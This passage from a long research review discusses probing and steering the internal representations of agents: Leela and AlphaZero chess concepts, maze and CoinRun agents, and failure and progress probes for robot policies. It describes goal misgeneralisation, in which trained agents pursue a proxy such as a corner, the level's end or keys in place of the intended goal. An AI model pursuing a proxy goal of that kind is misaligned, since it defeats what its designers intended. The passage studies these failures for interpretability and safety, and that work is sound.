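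In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that probes could still read the landing square of the seventh move, with low accuracy but better than on an untrained network. In 609 puzzles with two candidate lines, disrupting the squares of one line often made Leela choose the other. This is consistent with Leela weighing alternatives, though two competing patterns would produce the same result. Cruz also found that the mechanism varies with the type of position. The attention component that Jenner and colleagues had singled out matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved.

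Leela can also represent a line that it doesn't play. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if its network stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the winning move was the top choice at some intermediate layer, but the final output was a different move, usually a quiet one in place of a sacrifice. Probes could still identify the third move of the winning line with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles that Leela solved. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations in a late layer to reduce the weight on avoiding threats, Leela solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles.

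A hindsight label would have been wrong in all of these positions. It would have recorded the quiet move and whatever followed, while the network still contained the winning line and that line still influenced the output. Sandmann and colleagues could look for the line only because the puzzle database listed it. Nobody has a comparable set of answers for a robot or a maze agent.

### Where the other agents are going

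Hindsight labels can also come from another agent's behaviour. If agent A's activations predict where agent B will end up, A may have inferred B's intention.

In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018), Matiisen, Labash and colleagues tested this with three agents that had to cover three landmarks, one each, without colliding. Each agent observes the positions of the landmarks and the other agents. The label for every step is the landmark a given agent covers at the end of the episode. Matiisen and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each of the 25 steps on three quarters of 4,000 episodes and tested it on the rest.

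Probes on the first hidden layer predicted the other agents' landmarks with 50 to 70 per cent accuracy, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. They were more accurate than probes on the raw observations or on the second hidden layer. Probes on the agent's own actions did no better than chance. The first layer therefore makes the information easier to read, and some of it is lost by the second, which presumably encodes more about the agent's own next action.

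These figures come from agents trained with a modified method, which shuffles their order in every training episode to break habits that agents had developed under the standard method. One of those earlier agents took landmark 3 in 99 per cent of the episodes in which the team covered all the landmarks, so a probe could predict its "intention" almost perfectly by always giving the same answer. Matiisen and colleagues then paired this agent with two scripted partners that always went to fixed landmarks. The team covered all the landmarks in 78 per cent of episodes when the partners left landmark 3 free, and in 5 per cent when they left landmark 1 free.

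A recent blog post, *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, applies the Sokoban method to two agents that must each pass through one of three corridors to reach separate goals. Neither agent sees the other's goal. A probe on one agent's activations predicted the partner's corridor with a macro F1 of 0.344 at the start, which is chance, and 0.903 by the fifth step. The initial score is reassuring because the activations shouldn't contain information about a random goal before the partner has moved. But by the fifth step the partner may be close enough to its corridor for its position to reveal the choice, and the post gives no observation baseline. Both agents also share one set of weights, so the network may be reusing what it learned about its own behaviour. Adding the probe's weights to the activations slightly changed the agent's next action but didn't redirect the agent.

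A network can also predict a partner's intention without reading any agent's activations. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) used Overcooked, a game in which two players make soup together. The game supplies labels for 44 high-level actions, such as picking up an onion or delivering a dish. Ni and colleagues trained separate networks to predict these actions from observations, then used the predictions to choose a strategy suited to the partner. A probe on a player's activations would have to be more accurate than a predictor like this to provide much evidence about the player.

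### Progress and failure in robots

Robot researchers use the same procedure to build alarms. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, took successful demonstrations and labelled each step with the fraction of time remaining, 1 − t/T. They trained linear probes to predict this from the activations of π0.5, a vision-language-action model. During a new rollout, the alarm compares the probe's output with the time that should remain:

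score(t) = probe output − (1 − t/μ)

where μ is the average length of a successful demonstration. For example, if demonstrations take 100 steps on average, 40 per cent of the time should remain at step 60. A probe output of 0.7 gives a score of 0.3, which means that the robot is well behind.

π0.5 grew out of PaliGemma, a model trained on images and text, through further training on robot actions. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared probes on the two, and on Robometer, a model that judges progress from robot videos. R² measures how well each probe predicted progress in successful rollouts, and AUROC how well its alarm separated failed rollouts from successful ones.

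| Network the probe reads | R² for progress | AUROC for failure |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, trained on actions | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| PaliGemma | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Robometer, adapted to these tasks | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Robometer, unadapted | 0.63 | 0.61 |

The activations of π0.5, the action-trained model, predict progress better than those of PaliGemma, the model it came from. Bhardwaj and colleagues credit the action training, but π0.5 had also seen 5,000 demonstrations from the same simulated benchmark, and PaliGemma hadn't, so some of the advantage may come from familiarity with the scenes. PaliGemma has never controlled a robot, so its activations can't contain the robot's plan. They still predict most of the variation in progress, evidently because much of it is visible in the picture.

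Results from monitors that use only camera images also suggest that the activations add little in familiar scenes and a good deal in new ones. These monitors detect unfamiliar images rather than estimate progress, so they are only a rough observation baseline. On familiar tasks, the better monitor separated failed from successful rollouts almost as well as the progress probe, with an AUROC of 0.881 against 0.909. It was better than the probe at identifying whether a given moment came after the failure, at 0.857 against 0.788. On tasks left out of training, its AUROC for whole rollouts fell to 0.667, while the probe's was 0.900.

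On a real robot, the probe's AUROC for single moments ranged from 0.66 to 0.92 on five tasks, but was 0.26 when the robot had to pour coffee beans into a bowl. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that beans can spill by chance even when the robot moves normally. That could explain a score near 0.5, but not one well below it. A probe trained on other tasks scored 0.84 on pouring. With only 20 rollouts per task, neither the 0.26 nor the 0.84 is very reliable.

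Failure probes predict the outcome itself, and their makers have to decide which steps of a failed rollout count as failing. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, compared four answers, using failure times that a language model had marked from video:

- every step before the failure, with the later steps left out;
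- only a short window before the failure, again with the later steps left out;
- the window and everything after it;
- the whole rollout.

They argue that a probe trained on steps after the failure learns what a dropped bowl looks like instead of what comes before a drop. On the largest of their simulated benchmarks, labelling every step before the failure gave the best early detection. They measured the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 per cent. Random alarms would score at most about 20 per cent. On types of manipulation absent from training, their probe scored 39.0 per cent, against 30.1 for SAFE-LSTM, an earlier detector that labels the whole rollout. On an unfamiliar real-robot task, the scores were 25.8 and 25.1, so neither detector gave much early warning.

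Their detector is also a recurrent network with 6.6 million parameters. That is fine for an alarm, but, as with any large probe, it makes the result weaker evidence about what the robot policy represents. (Sparse autoencoders can look for features related to failure without any labels.)

### Predictable futures without a plan

A probe can correctly predict what an agent will do without the agent having planned it, because several other things also make an agent's future predictable. For example, probes can predict that a robot will drop a bowl, even though no robot policy plans to drop one.

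If the rules force a move, a probe can predict it without any information about the agent's choices. Suppose that a player has only one sensible continuation in 80 per cent of positions and three equally likely ones in the rest. A probe that identifies the forced moves and guesses the others will be right in 0.8 + 0.2 × 1/3, or about 87 per cent, of cases. The Leela puzzles may have this problem. In 83 per cent of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. Cruz could read the opponent's replies from the activations but found no clear sign that a reply's square directly affects Leela's choice when it differs from the squares of the solver's own moves. An experimenter can reduce the problem by scoring the probe only where the agent had a real choice, such as in mazes with two equally short routes.

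Habits also make an agent's future actions predictable. The agent that nearly always went to landmark 3 had other options, but it behaved much the same whatever the other agents did. Comparing the probe with the best baseline that always gives the same answer reveals a habit this simple. Detecting a more complicated habit, such as always going to the nearest landmark, requires a test in which following the habit and doing the task lead to different actions. Matiisen and colleagues used scripted partners to create such a test.

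Random events outside the agent's control, such as beans spilling, lower the probe's accuracy even when the agent has a clear plan. Other events outside the agent's control follow from the physics, so a probe can predict them from the scene. For example, a ball already rolling towards a hole will fall in whatever the agent intends.

An observation baseline can identify futures that are predictable from the observations, like that of the rolling ball, but it can't sort out every other case. When an agent has no memory and always does the same thing in the same situation, its next actions depend only on what it observes and how the world responds. A large enough network trained on the observations could learn to imitate the agent and predict its future as well as any probe. The baseline therefore has to be as simple as the probe. For agents with memory, like the Sokoban one, the baseline should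 also see the earlier observations, since the agent may just be remembering them.

Interventions are a better test of whether the activations contain a plan, provided that they test more than the next action. Changing the activations along almost any direction that feeds into the output can make an agent turn left once. If the activations contain a plan, changing it at one point should alter what the agent does many steps later, and those later steps should fit together. The long routes in Sokoban meet this standard better than any other result here. The corridor experiment does not meet it, because the agent's next action shifted a little but its route stayed the same.

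The corridor probe may have failed like the birth-year probes, by picking a direction that predicts the label but that the network doesn't use. The change may also have been too small. Taufeeque and colleagues had to tune the strength of the change for each probe, because strong changes made the agent act at random and weak ones had no effect.

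## Contrast pairs built from game states and search trees

Two rollouts with different hindsight labels usually differ in other ways too. An agent that left a maze by the north exit also walked through different corridors than one that left by another exit, and a probe for the exit may detect the corridors instead. Contrast pairs limit this problem for language models. The two main ways to make them without words are to edit one thing in the environment, or to compare a course of action the agent chose with one it considered and rejected.

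### Removing the cheese from a maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent that looks for cheese in mazes. Its network sees only an image of the maze. Langosco and colleagues had trained it on mazes where the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. In new mazes, where the cheese can be anywhere, the agent sometimes ignores it and heads for the top right corner. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

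The two goals conflict at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate, which Mini and colleagues call a decision square. In 5,239 rollouts with such a square, the agent reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time. A regression on three distances, including the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. The layout of the maze therefore partly determines which goal the agent pursues.

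To make a contrast pair, Mini and colleagues ran the network on a maze with the agent at its starting square, and then on the same maze without the cheese. They recorded the activations about halfway through the network, where there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that roughly maps onto the maze. The difference is the cheese vector:

v = h(maze with cheese) − h(same maze without cheese)

They then added a multiple of this vector to the activations wherever the agent stood in the maze:

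h′ = h + αv

Subtracting the vector (α = −1) made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision squares of 100 mazes. Adding it (α = +1) had no effect.

Part of the first result follows from arithmetic. At the starting square, subtracting v from the activations for the maze with cheese gives exactly the activations for the maze without it, so the output must be the same as if the cheese were absent. The vector's effect at other squares is more informative. In many mazes, subtracting the same vector made the agent's choices at every square match those it made when there was no cheese, though in a few it didn't. The vector also worked in a different maze if the cheese there was within about two squares of its original position.

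This last condition suggests that the vector represents cheese at a particular place rather than a general attraction to cheese. That may be why adding it had no effect. The network already represented the cheese at that place, and a stronger signal would not necessarily make the agent more likely to go there.

Mini and colleagues made a second vector by opening a path through the walls to the extreme top right corner and subtracting the activations for the original maze from those for the edited one. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the agent less likely to. Each vector therefore worked in only one direction, and this can't be predicted from the difference between two activations.

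### Where the network stores its target

Mini and colleagues looked at the activations for mazes with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels whose high values follow the cheese. They tested these channels by replacing the channels' activations with those from another maze. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the location of the cheese, but they also carry some other information.

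The researchers then tried to send the agent to places of their own choosing. Setting a single activation in one channel to 5.5, out of 32,768 activations in that layer, often made the agent walk to the corresponding part of the maze. They measured success by the average probability of taking the right step along the direct path to the target:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here pᵢ is the probability of the right action at step i. For example, a two-step path with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. In 13 by 13 mazes with no cheese, editing one channel gave an average score of 0.647 over all target squares, and editing all 11 gave 0.695.

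Putting real cheese on the target square worked even better than the edits. The network must therefore also represent the cheese's location outside these channels, or in a form that the edits don't reproduce. The edits also worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner, so the agent's other goal seems to have still affected its behavior.

The experiments support the claim that these channels carry the cheese's location to the rest of the network, which is narrower than Mini and colleagues' description of them as goal representations. Changing the channels changes where the cheese appears to be, and an agent with an unchanged preference for cheese would go to the new location. This leaves open what makes the agent choose between the cheese and the corner, which matters more for safety. The top-right vector comes closer to explaining that choice, since Mini and colleagues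 suspect that it raises the priority of going to the corner. But the two mazes used to compute it also have different walls, so the vector may simply represent an open path.

Cheese in a maze is unusually convenient to edit because removing it leaves the walls and routes unchanged. Editing a chess position usually changes other things too, and no edit can make the agent intend to attack the king. For a concept that depends on the agent, the difference between the two halves of the pair has to come from the agent itself.

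### Chosen and rejected lines in AlphaZero

AlphaZero's tree search can supply that difference. Before choosing a move, the search examines many possible continuations, or lines, and records how often it visited each position and its estimate of each move's value. The line it rates best and a line it rates worse form a contrast pair. Both start from the same position, and neither has been played yet.

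Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, used such pairs to look for chess concepts that people don't have. They published a revised version as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They represent a concept as a vector v with one weight for each activation in a layer, and find it by solving an optimisation problem:

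minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every t ≤ T

Here z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the network's activations for the positions after t moves of the chosen and rejected lines, respectively, and T is the length of the lines. The inequalities require the concept to be at least as strong in the chosen line as in the rejected one at every step. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and minimising it pushes most of them to zero. In practice the left side has to exceed the right by some margin, because a vector of zeros satisfies the inequalities as written.

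Suppose that a layer has three activations and the margin is 1:

| Step | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 0, −1) |
| 2 | (2, 0.5, 1) | (1, 1, 0.5) | (1, −0.5, 0.5) |

The solution is v = (1, 0, 0), which gives differences of 2 and 1. Only the first activation is higher in the chosen line at both steps, so it gets all the weight. We can't tell from the calculation what that activation represents.

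Many vectors can fit a single pair, so Schut and colleagues added rejected lines that branch off from the chosen line at later moves. Each extra line adds inequalities, which rule out some vectors that fit the first pair by accident. If a concept matters only to the player whose turn it is, the inequalities apply only to every second position.

The search may have preferred a line for one of three reasons:

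- In active planning, the chosen line increases something, such as the activity of the player's pieces.
- In prophylactic planning, it avoids something that the rejected line would bring about, such as the loss of a piece. The inequality is then reversed.
- In a random choice, the two lines are about equally good and the search happened to settle on one.

Schut and colleagues exclude random choices by dropping pairs whose estimated values and visit counts are similar. This filter is sensible, but it also discards pairs in which the two lines are equally good for very different reasons.

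Someone has to look at the positions to decide whether a plan is better described as active ("keeps the pieces active") or prophylactic ("avoids passive pieces"), because the mathematics doesn't distinguish them. If v satisfies the inequalities in one direction, −v satisfies them in the other, and the sum of absolute weights is the same for both. The same pair therefore gives a vector for something AlphaZero seeks and the opposite vector for something it avoids.

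Schut and colleagues also checked the optimisation on concepts with known labels, using single positions and requiring v · z ≥ 0 wherever the concept was present. The method found good vectors from few examples. The optimisation can therefore recover a concept when the examples share one, but this check doesn't establish that a preferred line and a rejected one differ in a single concept.

### Two filters for the candidates

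Schut and colleagues looked for new concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 Elo points higher, so it would score about 61 per cent against the weaker one. The differences between the two must have developed late in training, so they are unlikely to be basic.

They chose the layers by comparing AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters. They ran 17,184 positions from each set of games through the network and counted the independent directions that the activations covered. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. In the policy layer, AlphaZero's games covered 6,771 and the human games 6,544. The raw input showed no such gap, with 728 directions for AlphaZero's games and 730 for the human games, so a greater variety of positions doesn't explain the difference.

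The first filter tests whether a concept can be taught. For each candidate vector, the researchers looked for other positions, which they call prototypes, where AlphaZero's chosen and rejected lines satisfy the same inequalities. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero's network that agreed with the final one on the best move in fewer than 20 per cent of the test prototypes. They trained it to copy the final network's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

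This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Such a high rate isn't surprising. Comparing a ten-move line with five rejected ones gives at most 50 inequalities, and the vector has 16,384 weights to fit them with, one for each activation in layer 19. Some vector will nearly always satisfy the inequalities, even if the preference for that line had no single reason behind it. Most of the evidence that a vector represents a concept therefore comes from the filter.

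After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes for a surviving concept, a student reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 further training steps of self-play. But students trained on prototypes also beat the comparison students on random positions, so some of what they learned was evidently general chess skill rather than the particular concept.

The second filter tests for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to reconstruct each vector from k of the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and again from k of those in human games:

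novelty = error with human directions − error with AlphaZero's directions

Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if this score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates. About 17 of every 1,000 original vectors passed both filters. A positive score means that AlphaZero's games express the direction better than human games do. The researchers acknowledge that a player might still recognise the idea, because a new concept can be closely related to familiar ones such as sacrifice or long-term weakness.

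### Teaching the concepts to four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the concepts. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In phase 1 they looked for the best move without help. In phase 2 they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In phase 3 they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The grandmasters never saw a name or description for any concept.

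| Grandmaster | Solved in phase 1 | Solved in phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but these counts and the net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement is probably still real, but the evidence for it is weaker than their standard error implies.

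It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues point out that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have primed them to look for counterintuitive moves of any kind. The researchers could have tested this with a control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions for unrelated concepts before attempting the same final puzzles, but so few players are this strong that such a group would have been hard to recruit.

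In one puzzle that illustrates a concept, a grandmaster chose to develop a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first attacks a knight with the bishop, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreats to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakens the defence of Black's king, which makes a later queen sacrifice work. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

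Schut and colleagues describe the idea the examples share as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, often by improving piece placement. That description would fit many good chess moves, and they concede that it isn't clear what makes the examples a single concept.

### What a preference leaves unnamed

The blog post *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero* groups this method with the maze vectors and contrast-consistent search because all of them find directions from contrast pairs. In the maze, the experimenter removed the cheese and so knows what differs within a pair. For pairs from AlphaZero's search tree, the experimenter knows only that the search preferred one line to the other, so the label is "preferred by the agent" and the method is supposed to find the reason for the preference.

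An agent can prefer one line of play for several reasons. The chosen line may win a pawn, open a file for a rook and keep the king safe, and the smallest vector that separates the lines may combine parts of all three. Schut and colleagues looked for one concept per plan but acknowledge that a plan may involve more.

In nearly every pair, the difference could also be explained by the chosen line leading to better positions. A direction that tracks the network's own estimate of the result would satisfy many of the inequalities whatever the plan was. The resulting vector would represent "this side is winning" but not how AlphaZero plans to win. This could also help explain why students trained on prototypes improved on random positions. Comparing lines with the same estimated value but different plans would be a useful check, but the filter for random choices removes exactly those pairs.

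To interpret the vectors, Schut and colleagues linked them in a graph to concepts that already had labels, including some from Stockfish. The concept in the puzzles above was connected to White's control of space and to recapturing pieces. The labels that the search made unnecessary at the start thus return at the end, when someone has to say what a vector means. Chess has centuries of theory and many expert players to help with this, whereas a warehouse robot has neither. (Contrastive sparse autoencoders for chess also compare lines of play, but split the difference into many learned features.)

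### Robots that don't search

Most robot policies have no search tree, so researchers have used successful and failed rollouts as the two halves of a pair. For π0.5, the vision-language-action model that the progress probes read, *RoboIRS* (2026) subtracts the average activations of failed rollouts from those of successful ones, or uses the weights of a linear classifier trained to tell them apart. π0.5 generates movements by denoising random numbers in ten steps, and *RoboIRS* computes a separate difference vector for every layer, denoising step and action token. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) includes a simpler version as a baseline, with one averaged vector per task.

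Such a pair is much less controlled than two lines from one search tree. A failed run may contain a dropped cup, an arm in an odd position and many extra steps, and any of these can dominate the average. Like any hindsight label, the outcome also doesn't show what the robot was trying to do.

Comparing even well-matched rollouts can fail to isolate the decision that separates them. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) showed this in *Policy Gradient Steering* with a small agent that can reach its goal by an upper or a lower route. Without steering, it took the upper route 43 per cent of the time. To steer it upwards, the researchers subtracted the average activations on lower-route runs from those on upper-route runs and added the result to the agent's activations, but it then took the upper route 41 per cent of the time. The main method from *COAST*, which compares the patterns of variation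 in the two groups, reached 49 per cent.

The reason is easy to see at the square where the routes separate. The agent has no memory, so its activations depend only on what it observes, and at that square it observes the same thing whichever way it then goes:

h⁺ − h⁻ = h − h = 0

The activations differ only after the agent has moved, so an average over whole runs describes the squares along each route and may contain nothing that affects the choice of route. Policies like π0.5 may partly avoid this problem because they start from random numbers, so their activations can differ before the robot moves. The pairs from AlphaZero's tree have the same problem. Their vectors describe what the preferred positions have in common, and only an intervention could show that the same direction influences the choice of move.

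Poupart and colleagues use the action instead of a difference between states. For each step they compute the gradient of the log probability of the chosen action, which is the direction in which to change the activations to make that action more likely. They then average these gradients, weighted by how well the run turned out:

v = average of (G − b) ∇ₕ log π(a | o)

Here o is the observation, a is the action, π(a | o) is the probability of a given o, G is the later score and b is a baseline such as the average score. The two actions at the fork have different gradients even though the activations are identical. Adding this vector raised the share of upper routes to 82 per cent.

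The result can change behaviour but is less useful as a label. Someone still has to define the score, and Poupart and colleagues warn that an effect on behaviour doesn't establish what a vector means. In a chess network that imitates human players, they fitted a separate vector for each of three tactics (forks, pins and skewers), using 40 puzzles per tactic. On average, applying a tactic's vector multiplied the probability of the right move in that tactic's puzzles by about 1.5. Applying all three multiplied it by about 2.2, so adding the other two vectors helped about as much as the matching one. A "fork" vector may therefore be largely a general push towards tactical moves.

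### Editable simulators and imagined rollouts

Editing needs a simulator that can load an altered state, or at least an image that an experimenter can alter. Most game networks and simulated robots meet this requirement. With a physical robot, someone can take the cup off the table, but the light and the position of the arm may change between the two recordings. Altering the camera image avoids this problem. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (2026) pairs clean images with noisy ones, and normal camera views with shifted ones. Because many altered inputs still lead to success, it aims to contrast the clean inputs with only those altered ones that made the robot fail. This suits repairing behaviour, but the two groups then differ in both image quality and outcome, so the vector doesn't isolate either.

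To compare lines of play, an experimenter needs an agent that generates alternatives and ranks them. AlphaZero and Leela do this when they run with search. The Sokoban agent doesn't do this in any form the experimenter can read. The experimenter could copy its simulator, try different moves and rank the results, but the ranking would be the experimenter's, not the agent's.

A planner that uses a world model is more like AlphaZero. It proposes many action sequences, predicts the latents that each would lead to, scores the sequences and carries out the best one. An experimenter could save the best sequence and a rejected one, then require v · z⁺(t) to exceed v · z⁻(t), using the predicted latents in place of AlphaZero's activations. All the sequences start from the same observation, and the robot doesn't need to perform the rejected ones.

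The scoring determines whether the resulting preference belongs to the agent. If the planner ranks sequences by their distance from a goal image that its designer supplied, the vector will mostly recover the designer's goal. A learned estimate of future reward would be more informative, since it may differ from what the designer intended. The rejected sequences also have to be plausible. If most of them are random jerks of the arm, the simplest vector may represent smooth movement. A better contrast would pair the best sequence with others that took a different route and scored nearly as high.

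The predictions may also be wrong. A planner using the model from Tan and colleagues that got the effect of drag backwards might reject a gentle push because it wrongly predicts that the object will slide off the table. The contrast pair would then correctly record the planner's preference, but an observer who knew the real physics could easily misread the reason for it.

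## Why the same behaviour fits several goals

A planner that rejects a gentle push may be trying to keep an object off the floor and overestimating how far it will slide, or it may be trying to get the object onto the floor and correctly expecting the push to be too weak. A record of the choice therefore can't show which goal to use as the label. Hindsight labels and pairs from a search tree both have this problem. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer goals from behaviour, have worked out the extent of this ambiguity.

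### Different rewards, same policy

Reinforcement learning expresses a goal as a reward function R(s, a, s′), the number an agent receives when action a takes it from state s to state s′. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The optimal policy has the highest average total discounted reward.

Training goes from a reward to a policy, and inverse reinforcement learning goes from a policy back to a reward, usually finding many that fit. For instance, if the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so a zero reward fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) therefore began *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* by characterising all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal.

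Many of the alternatives are less trivial than zero. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue them. The best-known family comes from potential shaping, which dates from 1999:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ can be any number for each state, except that it must be zero where an episode ends. After discounting, the γΦ(s′) added at one step of a path cancels the −Φ(s) of the next, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The total reward of every path from the same start therefore changes by the same amount, so the best path stays the best.

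For example, suppose an agent must pass through a doorway to reach a coin worth 10, with γ = 0.9. Let Φ be 10 at the doorway and 0 everywhere else.

| Step | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Start to doorway | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Doorway to coin | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |
| Doorway back to start | 0 | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 |
| Discounted total from start to coin | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 |

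R₁ gives a reward only for getting the coin. R₂ gives a reward for entering the doorway, penalises the agent for going back and gives nothing for the coin. An optimal agent would behave the same under either reward function, even if someone moved the walls, so we can't tell from its behaviour whether the doorway is a goal or just a means of getting the coin.

Changing the discount factor can help distinguish the goals. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show this for agents whose objective also favours some randomness. Suppose the agent in the example could instead take a snack worth 7 straight away, which ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, both rewards favour the doorway. With γ = 0.5, the coin is worth only 5 at the start under R₁, so the agent should take the snack, while under R₂ the doorway is still worth 9. But an experimenter can't change the discount factor of a trained network, so they would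 have to train a second one and assume that it ended up with the same goal.

Mistakes can also be informative, provided that the agent makes serious ones less often than minor ones. We can learn only which action is best from a perfect agent, but the frequency of each mistake lets us infer how much worse the other actions are. Skalse and colleagues prove that even unlimited data of this kind leaves potential shaping undetermined. They also prove that a reward inferred in one environment can be almost unconstrained in another where actions have different effects. This is a problem when labelling a robot's goals in a simulator whose physics is slightly wrong.

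### Agents that may be irrational

These results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns a reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They call the rule that turns rewards into policies a planner, p, and look for pairs that explain the observed policy π:

p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward, some planner would produce that policy from that reward. For example, a chess program that wins every game could have the goal of winning and choose good moves, have the goal of losing and always choose the worst moves for that goal, or have no goal and play a fixed move in each position.

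One might hope to pick the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and argue that this doesn't help. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only two minus signs, so the program that wants to lose is about as simple as the one that wants to win. The explanation without a goal is hardly longer than a description of the policy itself, and a realistic account of the agent's wishes and biases is probably longer. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the goal or the planner that observation can't supply. (A separate impossibility result concerns labels for what a system knows.)

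Armstrong and Mindermann write about human preferences. For a trained network, the experimenter also knows the training reward and the algorithm, so it is very implausible that a chess program wants to lose. But this knowledge only covers situations that came up in training, where several goals may have led to the same reward.

### CoinRun

This happened in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. The cheese-seeking maze agent, from the same study, misgeneralised in a similar way.

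*CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports a later experiment in which a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A baseline that just cycled through three rightward moves got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. A hindsight label for "reached the coin" would therefore be true in most runs of an agent that wasn't looking for the coin.

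The agent might have learned "go to the wall" rather than "go right", since both goals fit the training levels. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable, and the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there. But the agent's critic, a component that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference. The critic and the part that chooses actions had apparently learned different substitutes for the coin.

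In another task, the agent had to collect keys to open chests and got a reward for each chest it opened. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, though half of the keys were useless. Collecting keys, which had been a means to the reward in training, now looked like a goal. The doorway example has the same ambiguity, but no change to the maze could reveal it there.

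Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level was enough for the agent to pursue coins anywhere.

The same imbalance can mislead someone testing a probe. Suppose an experimenter labels each of 10,000 CoinRun states "right" or "not right", depending on what a goal requires next. The goals "reach the coin" and "go right" give different labels in only 200 states, for instance because the coin is behind the agent. A probe that has perfectly learned "go right" then scores 98 per cent against the labels for "reach the coin", even though it mislabels all 200 states where the two goals differ.

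A second probe might have learned "reach the coin" but make random errors in 3 per cent of states. Its overall score of 97 per cent looks slightly worse, but it gets about 194 of the 200 states where the candidate goals differ right. The two probes can be distinguished only on those 200 states, and a random test sample of 500 would contain about ten of them. The experimenter should therefore list the candidate goals first, then report accuracy on the states where they differ. If there are no such states, more data of the same kind won't help, and the experimenter has to build an experiment that creates them.

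### Intention without speech

To label an intention, one also has to say what would count as one. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give a definition that doesn't require the agent to say anything. An agent intended an effect if guaranteeing that effect anyway would have made some other policy just as good for the agent:

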